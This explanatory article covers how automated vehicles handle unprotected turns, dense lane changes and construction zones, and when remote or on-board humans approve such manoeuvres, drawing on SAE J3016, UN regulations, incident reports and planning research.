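# Unprotected turns, dense lane changes and construction zones: when automated vehicles need human approval

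## The manoeuvres, the operating limits and the meaning of approval

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck whose hardware and software do some or all of the driving. One with nobody at the wheel might be waiting at a junction to turn left across two oncoming lanes, in a country that drives on the right. It and the oncoming traffic both have a green light, but a delivery van waiting opposite to turn left blocks its view of both lanes. The vehicle can go, creep forward for a better look, wait for the lights to change, or send its camera images to a person in an operations centre and wait for approval. Engineers, companies and regulators disagree about whether human approval should be compulsory for this turn and for a few other manoeuvres where a mistake is serious and the situation is often unclear.

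The turn in the scene is an unprotected turn, which means it goes across or into traffic that has priority, with no signal phase holding that traffic back. It is difficult because the vehicle cannot see what is coming up behind the van. Gap acceptance is the decision that there is enough time to go before the next conflicting vehicle arrives. When that vehicle is hidden, the length of the gap has to be guessed.

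In a dense lane change, the other vehicles are easy to see, and the difficulty is predicting what their drivers will do. There is no comfortable gap until somebody makes one, and the driver behind may be about to slow down or close up. In construction zones, crews have replaced the usual road layout with cones, temporary signs and fresh paint, and a vehicle can detect every cone and still misread the route they mark. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported a recall by Waymo, a US operator of driverless taxis, after several of its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

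### Who drives, and within what limits

Whether a human is available to approve a manoeuvre depends on the kind of system. The usual vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), as the standard is titled, sorts systems into six levels, from 0 (a human does everything) to 5 (the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could). The argument about approval mostly concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4.

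At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while a human driver in the car supervises, catches what the system misses and remains responsible. This is a driver assistance system, though SAE International prefers the term "driver support". The human is still the driver even after they stop paying attention.

A system at Level 3 or above is called an automated driving system (ADS). Its hardware and software do all the driving within set conditions, without needing a human to watch the road continuously. A Level 3 ADS still needs a person who is ready to take over. When it nears its limits or something breaks, it issues a request to intervene and, if it can, keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person takes over. A Level 4 ADS must handle these situations by itself, which is why a driverless taxi can carry passengers with the front seat empty.

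SAE levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the system, though they are easily misread as grades of performance. The manufacturer assigns a level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE International concedes that no complete set of tests could verify it. A passenger can learn from "Level 4" who is driving, but not how well the vehicle turns left.

The J3016 standard includes manoeuvre planning in its definition of driving, along with steering, braking and watching the road. It excludes only choices such as the destination and departure time. This matters for approval because deciding to turn now, rather than after the next car, is part of driving under that definition.

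The technical term for the "set conditions" is the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, traffic, places) for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of SAE International's examples is an ADS that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. All of these conditions must hold at once, but a brief lapse does not necessarily count as leaving the ODD. A Level 3 system that requires visible lane lines may continue across a short stretch of worn paint, using its map or the vehicle ahead, and call on the human only if the lines stay missing for longer. The system itself determines when its conditions no longer hold, which is a problem in construction zones because the evidence it needs to decide this is confusing there.

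Manufacturers may set an ODD for business reasons, such as revenue and risk management, as well as technical ones, according to a footnote in J3016. Authorities can then restrict operation further. In Germany, an ODD might be urban traffic in central Europe, while the road traffic authority separately approves an operating area that can be as small as one specific route, according to *Automated and Autonomous Driving* (2025), a presentation by the testing organisation TÜV SÜD. These limits determine whether a given manoeuvre is allowed, allowed on approval or excluded.

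The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle reaches when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 ADS must be able to reach it without help, perhaps by pulling onto the shoulder or just stopping in its lane. The car facing the van is waiting, which is ordinary driving, so it is not in a minimal risk condition. But if it edges into the junction, requests approval and gets no reply, stopping there for good is a poor way to end the trip, since a minimal risk condition reduces risk without eliminating it.

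### Four arrangements that pass for approval

"Human approval" can refer to four different arrangements, and in two of them nobody approves a manoeuvre at all.

The most familiar form of approval involves a driver in the car. The system proposes to overtake a slow lorry, and the driver confirms with a button or the indicator. If this is a driver assistance system, the human is driving throughout, and the confirmation adds a deliberate step to the supervision the driver already had to provide. At Level 3, the same press can instead hand the driving to the automated driving system (ADS). J3016 describes a highway overtaking feature that passes a slower vehicle once the driver, or the person in reserve, activates it. From that moment the ADS is driving, and nobody has to supervise the pass.

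J3016 has two terms for what a human can do from a distance when no driver is on board. Remote assistance is information or advice that a human gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the ADS keeps driving. Remote driving is steering, braking or accelerating the vehicle in real time. The 2021 revision added both terms. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), an interviewer remarked that they seemed "a bit over the horizon" for the industry.

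In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies asking how their remote staff work. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes remote assistance for driverless trucks. Specialists supply information or advice but cannot steer or brake, and the truck acts on a suggestion only if its automated driving system finds a safe way to do so. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. A remote assistant's role is therefore to judge whether the vehicle's plan makes sense, not to tell it to stop for a cyclist.

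Some companies let that person approve the plan itself. According to May Mobility's letter to Markey, its agents can suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes, when these may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. Motional, another developer, described a vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends its agent the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blockage. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, gives a construction example in AVSC (2023), its best practice on guiding a vehicle without directly controlling it. As described in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, machinery blocks a lane and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is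 not normally allowed to drive. The ADS requests confirmation, a person looks at the images and agrees, and the vehicle follows the lines.

In all of these cases, the ADS is driving both before and after a human approves the manoeuvre. The same is true under French law. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) describes a decree that allows an authorised remote operator to acknowledge manoeuvres the system proposes, and adds that the system remains responsible for carrying them out.

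If manoeuvre planning is part of driving, then a person who can stop a turn by refusing approval has some share in the driving, whatever the definitions call it. SAE International avoids this conclusion by classing the person's contribution as information or advice. That works well enough when the ADS could have gone ahead regardless, but it seems less convincing when the vehicle cannot move until someone approves.

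A remote human may also only answer a factual question. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator, describes an example. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children on the other side of the road. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally during that stop.

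The ADS was driving the whole time, and nobody had approved a manoeuvre, but the wrong answer removed the reason for waiting. The investigation is still open, so it is too early to say how much that reply affected the software, but the sequence suggests that answering a factual question can have the same effect as giving permission. In one of J3016's own examples, a remote assistant does both, identifying an object in the lane as an empty bag and instructing the vehicle to proceed.

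Finally, a human can take over the driving. A Level 2 driver takes the wheel, or the person in reserve at Level 3 responds to a request to intervene, and from then on the human is the driver. Taking over from a distance is remote driving, which most of the seven companies rule out. The exception is Tesla, where, according to its letter, remote operators may assume direct control as a last resort, starting from no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving, with which an agent could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph and fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. The word "approval" fits takeover poorly, because the human replaces the vehicle's plan instead of judging it.

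Manoeuvre approval, in the strict sense, is a human's yes or no to a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed but not yet started. A driver's button press and a remote agent's acceptance of a plan both count. Approval permits the vehicle to act but does not oblige it to. Motional's ADS will not proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, even if the agent has approved the plan, and May Mobility's can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion.

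The companies differ more than that suggests, most clearly in what the vehicle does without an answer from a remote agent. If Motional's remote agents can't resolve a problem, the vehicle stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone out to it. Waymo's ADS continues to make its own decisions while a request is pending, and the company reports that the system resolves the large majority of its requests before an agent replies.

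### A divided practice

No general rule requires a human to approve these manoeuvres, and driverless services make many of them without approval. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the seven companies' replies, found that remote staff provide "guidance, approvals, or clarifications", that the mix varies by company, and that no federal standards govern this assistance. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell what share of unprotected turns or lane changes involves a human.

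For one company, Waymo, it is possible to estimate a rough upper limit on how often people approve manoeuvres. *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 34 rides per agent per hour, and the agents also handle collisions and check whether cabins are clean, so they cannot be approving every left turn.

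In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after incidents in construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States; it had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, which covers a further recall over closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control, notes that this left the fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

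There are roughly three views on how automated vehicles should handle these manoeuvres. The first is that the operating limits should exclude a manoeuvre until the developer has shown that the vehicle can handle it. The second is that a human should approve it, so the vehicle proposes the turn or merge and waits for approval. The third is that the vehicle should decide, with remote staff offering advice that the automated driving system can reject.

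## Why turns across traffic and dense lane changes are hard

The remote assistant or vehicle deciding on a turn across traffic has to decide almost everything before the vehicle moves. The vehicle must detect each oncoming car, measure its speed, predict when it will reach the point where the two paths cross, and choose a gap. Once committed, the vehicle must clear the oncoming lanes and then the crosswalk on the street it is entering, where pedestrians often have a walk signal during the same green light. If someone steps out during the turn, the vehicle has to stop with its rear still in the oncoming lanes, so even a long gap in traffic is of little use when pedestrians are about to enter the crosswalk.

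### How early the vehicle commits

*Safe Decision and Control of Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020), by Oh, Zhang and colleagues from the University of Michigan and Ford, reduces the turn to a comparison of two times. It defines a "conflict zone" of 3.8 by 6.4 m where the paths cross. The turn is safe if the turning car's rear bumper leaves this zone before the oncoming car's front bumper enters it.

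In the engineers' worked case, the oncoming car's rear axle was 43.8 m from the zone and the car was travelling at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), so its front bumper would arrive in 3.2 seconds. The planned turn fitted into that time, but the simulated car responded to commands half a second late and was still in the zone when the other car arrived. The engineers had taken the gap from track tests with human drivers, using the choices of a driver who raced cars. A second driver was much more cautious at the same distances and speeds.

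The study's remedy was to recalculate both times continuously, and to refuse or abandon the turn if they overlap. A moving car can abandon the turn only until it passes the last point from which full braking still stops it short of the zone. With the limits used in the study (acceleration of 5 m/s², braking of 8 m/s² and the half-second delay), a car moving at 4 m/s passes that point 5.3 m before the zone. The zone begins only 6.8 m into the turn, so a car that sets off briskly passes that point within roughly its first two metres. Any human approval has to come before then, and the gap keeps shrinking while the car waits for an answer.

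Both cars in this study broadcast their position and speed by radio, so the turning car received the oncoming car's data even when that car was out of sight. An automated vehicle on an ordinary road cannot rely on oncoming cars to broadcast this, so it has to detect them with its own sensors.

### How far it has to see

The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) sets the sight distance at a junction by multiplying the speed of the main-road traffic by a gap time that is the same at all speeds. In this it follows AASHTO, the American highway officials' association.

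For a left turn off the main road, TxDOT's *Case F-Left turns from the major road*, part of the Texas transport department's design guidance, gives a passenger car 5.5 seconds. Traffic at 45 mph covers 20.1 metres a second, and 20.1 × 5.5 is about 110 m. That is for a stopped car crossing one oncoming lane. Each further lane adds half a second, so the car in the opening scene, which has two lanes to cross, needs 6.0 seconds and about 121 m. An articulated lorry making the same turn needs 8.2 seconds, or 165 m, which is worth remembering when a developer moves its software from cars to trucks. (A driver turning left out of a side road, rather than into one, gets a longer allowance of 7.5 seconds.)

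These figures are for designing roads, and no rule requires a driver or an ADS to wait for a 5.5-second gap. The Michigan tests showed that drivers accept shorter ones. The figures are still a fair benchmark because they cover the whole turn from a standstill, with some margin. Speeding by an oncoming driver also shortens the gap. A car first seen at 110 m arrives in 5.5 seconds at 45 mph, but in 4.5 seconds at 55 mph. The automated vehicle therefore has to measure speed accurately at a distance where the oncoming car is still small in the image.

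The van opposite blocks most of this view. In an example with lanes 3.5 m wide, the van is 2 m wide and is waiting in the lane immediately to the left of the car's own, with its front bumper 20 m from the car's roof sensor. The van's outer edge is then 4.5 m to the left of the sensor. The middle of the nearer through lane is 7 m to the left, so by similar triangles the line of sight past the van meets it at 20 × 7 / 4.5, or 31 m. It meets the middle of the farther lane at 47 m. At 45 mph, a car emerging from behind the van in the nearer lane is about 1.5 seconds away, but the turn needs six seconds.

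Creeping forward helps less than one might expect. Driving straight ahead makes the view worse, because the van blocks more of it. From 10 m away, the car can see only 16 m up the nearer lane. It has to move sideways to see around the van. To see 72 m up the nearer lane, the sensor has to be about 12 m from the van and within half a metre of lining up with its outer edge. By then, the nose of a car angled into the turn is roughly at the edge of the lane it is trying to check. The van also blocks a remote assistant's view, because the assistant relies on the same cameras.

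### Planning around cars that may not be there

When a vehicle cannot see the road, it can still estimate what is likely to be on it. Engineers call this estimate a belief. It is a set of probabilities for everything relevant that is out of sight, including whether there is a hidden car, how fast it is going and whether its driver would slow down.

Suppose cars come down the nearer lane at random, one every ten seconds on average. The hidden stretch between 31 m and 121 m takes about 4.5 seconds to drive, so the chance that it contains at least one car is 1 − e^(−0.45), or 36%. If the vehicle waits a second and nothing appears, the closest part of the hidden stretch was empty a second ago, but more traffic may have entered at the far end, so the probability is still 36%. Waiting behind a fixed obstruction therefore provides almost no information about whether it is safe to go now. Creeping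 out to the position with a 72 m view cuts the probability to about 21%, and the vehicle also needs a shorter gap because it has already completed part of the turn.

Real traffic is less random than in this example because signals up the road bunch cars together, and the vehicle may still be tracking a motorcycle it detected before the van pulled up. But the example shows why planners for blocked views so strongly favor moving to see better.

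The older approach, from about 2018 onwards, treated driving as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The planner scores each action by its average result across the possible situations, weighted by their probability, and includes the value of what the vehicle will see next. It may therefore choose to creep forward, because the view from two metres further on may show that the road is clear. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work, including later versions that place "phantom" pedestrians or cars behind every obstruction. Its main criticism is that these methods are often too slow for the onboard computer. Assuming the worst about every hidden space needs less computation, but can make the vehicle so cautious that it hardly moves.

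Their own method keeps a running estimate of one number, the probability that the vehicle will stay out of a collision over a set period, given only what it can observe. The designer chooses a minimum, say 90%. The rule, which they call a probabilistic safety certificate, then limits how fast this probability may fall:

rate of change of P ≥ −0.2 × (P − 0.90)

When P is 95%, it may drop by at most one percentage point a second. When P has fallen to 85%, the vehicle must raise it by at least one point a second, usually by slowing down. These requirements translate into a simple limit on acceleration, which an onboard computer can calculate quickly. Estimating P for each position and speed takes longer and is done beforehand, using thousands of simulated approaches.

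Wang and colleagues tested the rule in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a road where a parked truck hid pedestrians who stepped out at random times and crossed at 1 m/s. They ran each controller 50 times from each of several starting positions. Starting 120 m away at 6 m/s, with the minimum set at 95%, their car got through safely in 98% of runs and took 23.5 seconds on average. A controller that braked whenever it estimated any hidden risk was just as safe but took 31.4 seconds. One that held its speed took 9.3 seconds and hit a pedestrian in 26% of runs. TransFuser, a driving model trained on examples, hit one in 30%. Starting 180 m away, their car took 26.9 seconds and had one collision in 50 runs, while the controller that braked for any hidden risk took 55.5 seconds and had none.

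One collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1% to about 11%, so these tests cannot rank the safer controllers. The targets are also far too loose for a street, where nobody would license a car that hit somebody on one crossing in twenty. The hidden road users in the tests were walking, whereas those behind the van may be travelling at 45 mph. The method should work with a different traffic model, as its designers say, but they have not yet shown this for a turn across traffic. It does require developers to state how much risk they accept, and lets them see how much delay that avoids.

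In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) aim for a guarantee instead of a probability. They use reachability analysis to compute every place where a hidden road user could be, given what the vehicle has seen so far. For example, a stretch of road that was visibly empty a second ago can now contain only cars that could have driven into it since. Their planner combines this with a tree of possible futures, in which a car may or may not appear from behind the obstruction. The vehicle can keep moving as long as it has a safe way out of every branch. In a simulated scene with a blocked view, the planner guaranteed that the vehicle would avoid a collision, and it was less cautious than a method that ignores what the vehicle will see later.

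A guarantee like this depends on assumed limits on how hidden road users can move. If the developer assumes that nobody exceeds the speed limit by more than 10 mph, the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who exceeds it by 30. Assuming that any driver might go that fast would cover this case, but the vehicle would again have to wait for the van to leave.

### Guessing whether the other driver will give way

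Even with the van gone and every car in plain view, the vehicle has to infer what the oncoming driver intends. Some drivers slow down to let a turning car through, while others speed up to keep it from turning. Their choice depends partly on what the turning car does, so the problem is a game in the mathematical sense.

The standard solution to such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which each driver's action is the best reply to the other's. This assumes that both drivers calculate perfectly and expect the same of each other. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that assumption. In its model, the turning driver can slow down, hold speed or accelerate, and the oncoming driver has five options of this kind. Each option's payoff combines safety, speed and priority. Drivers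 are more likely to choose better options, but they don't always choose the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff), where λ measures how rational the driver is. At λ = 0 the driver acts at random, and as λ grows the model approaches the Nash equilibrium.

The researchers fitted the payoffs and λ to 819 moments of conflict in drone footage of two junctions in Florida. On moments held back for testing, the model predicted the choice correctly about 79% of the time for both drivers. In the fitted model, oncoming drivers became more rational as they got closer to the crossing point, while turning drivers were most rational about 12 m away and less so after that.

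The models differ, for example, when two cars approach at the same low speed from almost the same distance. In the Nash model, the oncoming car has priority but brakes hard and lets the other car turn. In the fitted model, the oncoming car goes first while the turning car edges forward behind it. This is much closer to what people do, but it leaves 1.2 seconds between the two cars at the crossing point, compared with 4.7 seconds in the Nash model.

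Over 1,000 simulated encounters with random starting positions, the fitted model completed the manoeuvre in an average of 9.11 seconds, compared with 10.20 for the Nash model. The fitted model had 19 collisions and the Nash model had 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers' model had 15 before it was fitted. The fitted model was therefore faster and more realistic, but showed no sign of being safer. The collision counts are also hard to interpret because some encounters began with a car 10 m from the crossing point, travelling at up to 36 km/h. At that speed, a car needs 25 m to stop under the hardest braking in the model.

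For a vehicle waiting to turn, the probabilities may be more useful than the collision counts. In another Florida case, an oncoming car was 34 m away and travelling at 29 km/h. Its driver's most likely action was hard braking, with a probability of just 29%, while each of the other four options had a probability of 15% to 21%. A planner that keeps only the most likely prediction would treat this driver as giving way.

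### The gap that dense traffic does not contain

For lane changes, regulators have put a number on the gap. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, has a formula for driver assistance systems that change lanes once the driver switches on the indicator. It applies on divided roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The system must not start the manoeuvre if a car coming up behind in the target lane is closer than

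S = Δv·tB + Δv²/(2a) + v·tG

where v is the speed of the car changing lanes and Δv is how much faster the car behind is going. The driver behind starts braking after tB = 0.4 seconds, at a = 3 m/s². The first part of the formula is the ground that the car behind gains before braking, and the middle part is what it gains while braking down to the same speed. The last part leaves a gap that the car in front covers in tG = 1 second.

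For a car that pulls out at 100 km/h ahead of one doing 130, the formula gives 3.3 + 11.6 + 27.8, or about 43 m. If the car pulls out at 80 km/h instead, the distance rises to 60 m, mainly because the formula squares the difference in speed.

The system cannot change lanes just because it detects no vehicle behind, since its sensors have a limited range. The regulation requires them to detect vehicles at least 55 m back. It then sets a minimum speed for lane changes by assuming that a car is approaching at 130 km/h from just beyond the manufacturer's declared range. With the minimum range of 55 m, the system may change lanes only above about 85 km/h, unless it is already tracking a closer car and can calculate the distance directly. UN Regulation 171, which covers a newer class of driver assistance, states the same assumption explicitly. If the system detects no vehicle, it must assume that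 one is at the limit of its range and driving at the legal speed limit, up to 130 km/h. Researchers studying junctions with blocked views have been trying to avoid this kind of worst-case assumption.

Regulation 171 keeps the 3 m/s² figure and the one-second gap. It allows the 0.4-second delay only if the system has had the approaching vehicle fully in view for one second while the car was already drifting towards the line. Otherwise it requires a delay of 1.4 seconds. The regulation gives no number for turns. A system that crosses other traffic must "appropriately respond" to it, for example by giving way, so each manufacturer has to work out its own gap and justify it to the approval authority.

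In dense traffic, the formula requires more space than is available. Suppose both lanes of a jammed motorway are moving at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and the cars in the target lane are 1.2 seconds apart, measured from one front bumper to the next. All the cars are moving at the same speed, so Δv is zero and the required distance behind is v × 1 second, or 13.9 m. The front bumpers are 16.7 m apart, so if each car is 4.7 m long, there are 12 m of clear space between cars. The car changing lanes needs 13.9 m behind it and 4.7 m for itself, a total of 18.6 m even with its front bumper touching the car ahead. With a one-second gap in front as well, it needs 32.5 m. Every gap in this lane is too small, and the system cannot change lanes however long it waits unless another driver makes room.

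A helpful driver who slows by 10 km/h opens the missing 6.6 m in about two and a half seconds, and the full 20.5 m in just over seven. Under Regulation 79, the system must begin the manoeuvre between three and five seconds after the driver signals, or cancel it. So the helpful driver has to react to the indicator almost at once, and even then there will be little room in front. Regulation 171 allows seven seconds, and longer where national traffic rules permit.

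Germany made much the same complaint in a proposal to the UN working party in February 2020. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises the proposal. Germany argued that the formula ignored how the vehicles' movements change and so required gaps that "under some traffic conditions don't usually occur". It said that systems already on sale in Europe under exemptions had a good safety record, and that manufacturers should be free to use their own formula if they kept to the same safety principle. Another proposal replaced Germany's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the set of amendments that the working party adopted in 2021 left out a change to the tolerance in this paragraph of the regulation, which the carmakers' association had withdrawn.

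Germany had a point about dense traffic, although the formula is not especially cautious. It allows the system to pull out in front of a driver who will then have to brake firmly, at 3 m/s², and relies on that driver to do so. Under Regulation 171, a system that changes lanes after its driver confirms must also aim not to make anyone slow down "unless necessary due to the traffic situation", which it nearly always is in a jam.

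### Freezing, probing and forcing a way in

An automated vehicle that waits until it is certain may never go. Many planners first predict where everyone else will be, then look for a path through. In dense traffic, the range of predicted positions grows until it covers every path, so the vehicle stays where it is. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. At a junction, it can leave the vehicle halfway through a turn when the lights change. The problem occurs because the predictions wrongly assume that other drivers will do the same thing whatever the vehicle does.

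Planning software that accounts for other drivers' reactions can be too aggressive. If it assumes that they will always brake in time, it will find a gap almost anywhere.

People get round this by edging towards the lane and watching whether the driver behind drops back or closes up. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that does something similar. At each step, it generates many possible movements for the vehicle and groups similar ones together. For each group, a learned traffic model predicts several ways the surrounding drivers might respond. The planner scores every movement on progress and collision probability, with a heavy penalty if that probability exceeds a threshold. It then combines the movements, giving the best ones the most weight, and carries out only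 the first moment of the result before starting again.

This planner probes other drivers' intentions, although nobody programmed it to. When a driver's intentions are unclear, every place the driver might be in a few seconds counts towards the estimated risk. A small move that makes those intentions clear reduces the number of possible places, so it scores well. If the driver doesn't cooperate, the estimated risk of continuing jumps and the vehicle backs off.

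The researchers tested the planner in the nuPlan simulator against four simpler planners that used the same traffic model and method of choosing movements. They reported 20 runs for each scenario, with simulated drivers who ranged from helpful to stubborn.

| Planner | Left turn: collisions | Left turn: deadlocks | On-ramp: collisions | On-ramp: time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing planner | 0% | 5% | 0% | 8.3 s |
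| Predicts first, then plans | 5% | 15% | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Predicts reactions only to its previous plan | 5% | 10% | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Considers only the most likely reaction | 10% | 20% | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Predicts reactions but cannot probe | 10% | 30% | 15% | 9.1 s |

In the on-ramp tests, the planner that predicted first and then planned was cautious and merged the slowest, yet it still crashed in 10% of runs. The three planners that accounted for the approaching car's reactions without probing merged faster but crashed more often, because they overestimated the chance that it would yield.

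With 20 runs, each collision or deadlock changes a planner's rate by five percentage points. On the left turn, the probing planner had no collisions, two of its rivals had one each, and the others had two each. Zero collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The deadlocks differ more, with one for the probing planner and between two and six for the rest. In a third scenario, a merge into an adjacent lane, the probing planner succeeded 75% of the time and the others between 37.5% and 62.5%. These merge results deserve less weight because 37.5% and 62.5% of the 20 runs that Mustafa and colleagues give are not whole numbers. Still, the probing planner did best throughout, and because the planners shared much of their design, the probing probably explains a good part of the difference.

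Nosing in works only if the other driver is paying attention. The simulated drivers varied in how willing they were to yield, which is different from failing to notice the vehicle. A driver looking at a phone keeps a steady speed, as does one who has seen the vehicle and refuses to let it in, so in both cases the planner should conclude that the gap is not opening and pull back. The harder case is when a driver slows down for some other reason, such as a junction ahead, and the vehicle mistakes this for yielding.

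## Why construction zones are ambiguous

Construction zones are difficult because the vehicle has to work out what the objects in them mean, such as which side of a row of cones is the road. Most of the objects that matter stand still, so the vehicle has less motion to predict than at a junction or in a dense lane change.

Construction zones are hard to interpret because their layouts vary. Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) write in *ROADWork Dataset* that "no two work zones are truly alike". A familiar layout is fairly easy for an automated vehicle. In *Towards Full Automated Drive in Urban Environments*, Cosgun, Ma and colleagues (2017) demonstrated a modified Acura at a Californian test site in four kinds of scenario, including construction zones. The driver intervened three times in 44 runs covering 110 km, mostly because of GPS errors, but those runs varied only slightly. People also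 find work zones hard, and 954 people died in them in the US in 2021.

### Conflicting evidence

When a crew shifts a lane, it paints new lines, but the old ones often remain visible, especially on a wet road at night. The vehicle then needs a rule for choosing between the two sets, and the rule depends on the country. In Germany, temporary lines are yellow and override the permanent white ones, but in the United States a yellow line ordinarily separates traffic going in opposite directions.

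A detailed map helps a vehicle where lane paint is worn, but in a construction zone it can lead the vehicle into a closed lane because it shows the road as it was before the work began. Even a recent map may be wrong. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded one German motorway site by day and by night, about a week apart, and the layout had changed slightly between the recordings.

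The signs meant to settle these conflicts also need interpreting. Ghosh and colleagues found 360 different wordings on temporary signs in their US images. Some apply only to pedestrians or delivery vehicles, and others make sense only alongside a second sign. A vehicle that detects a "ramp closed" sign has to match it to the right ramp, which may look open because the crew has left room for its own trucks. Several of Waymo's cars drove past closures like this before the recall.

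Automated vehicles must avoid workers on foot and also follow directions from those who control traffic. In one sequence from Ghosh and colleagues, a flagger (a worker who controls traffic by hand) turns a STOP sign to SLOW while a truck is still coming the other way. The vehicle should go only after the sign has changed and the truck has passed. Hand signals are even harder to interpret, because a waving worker may be signalling to the vehicle or to the driver of a reversing truck. Ghosh and colleagues labelled the signs and arrows in their images but did not study gestures.

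### Two rows of cones and a gap

Suppose a vehicle drives at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in its direction. A row of cones begins on its left, along the line between the lanes. The row stops, and a second row begins 15 m later along the same line. The vehicle's sensors cannot yet detect what lies beyond.

The gap between the two rows of cones may be an opening, in which case the right lane is closed further on and traffic has to move left through the gap. Or the left lane may be the work area and the two rows a single barrier, with a few cones missing because a lorry knocked them over or the crew wanted access. The width of the gap does not show which is correct, because crews on faster roads place cones so far apart that a car could fit between almost any two.

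If the vehicle goes through the gap and the left lane is the work area, it drives in among people who may have their backs to the traffic. If it stays in the right lane and that lane is closed, it has to stop at the closure, past the gap, with other cars queuing behind it. This usually causes only a delay, provided the vehicle detects the closure in time. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun et al., 2025) cites a 2025 case in which a Xiaomi SU7 on driver assistance failed to slow down for a highway construction site, and three people died.

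Let p be the probability that the gap is the route, and suppose that wrongly entering the work area is 100 times as bad as wrongly staying out of it. Going through has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), and staying out has an expected loss of p. Going through is better only when p is above 100/101, or about 99%. Even at a ratio of ten to one, p has to exceed about 91%. A vehicle that estimates p at 90% should therefore stay in its lane, slow down and look for more evidence.

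If the vehicle first detects the gap from 60 m away and needs 30 m to stop short of it, braking at 3 m/s², it has a little over two seconds to look before it must start braking. An arrow board (a trailer with a large illuminated arrow) would probably resolve the ambiguity. Another vehicle going through the gap is weaker evidence, because that vehicle may belong to the crew.

### Recognising the equipment

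Ghosh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the ROADWork dataset because earlier driving image datasets contained few construction zones and labelled little equipment apart from cones. ROADWork has 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities, with 15 types of object outlined by hand. Nearly all the images show daytime scenes in good weather.

The first task is to find and outline each object. The usual measure is average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, outlines them closely and raises few false alarms. General-purpose detectors, which search for whatever object a user names, scored 4.2 at best. A standard detector scored about 30 after training on ROADWork. Two years later, Xie and colleagues reached 38 on the same test with a newer design, and 43 after adding simulated work zones to the training data. Because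 loose outlines also lower the score, 43 does not mean that the detector misses more than half the cones, but it is still far from reliable.

Distant signs are especially hard to read. An off-the-shelf text reader got 13% of the words right on signs that filled less than 32 by 32 pixels. Cutting out each detected sign and enlarging it raised this to about 35%. Signs that look this small are usually far away, so the vehicle has trouble reading them when the information would be most useful.

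Equipment also looks different from place to place, which matters to a company that opens service in a new city. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on one city and used current methods to adapt it to the others. It still scored almost 14 points lower on barricades than a detector trained on all the cities, and 21 points lower on vertical panels, the striped boards that often stand in for cones.

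Unlike ROADWork, the German recordings by Xie and colleagues include cameras facing in every direction and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. They cover 32 km of driving, with over 12,000 labelled frames and 227,399 three-dimensional boxes around vehicles, people and equipment. The researchers trained three detectors on different mixtures of data and tested all three on the real construction site. The table gives the detectors' daytime scores, converted to a scale of 100. These scores depend on how accurately a detector places each object's centre, so they are not comparable with ROADWork's.

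| Training data | LiDAR only | Cameras only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 45 | 11 | 8 |
| Simulated driving and work zones | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| The real work zone | 76 | 37 | 75 |
| All three | 79 | 41 | 83 |

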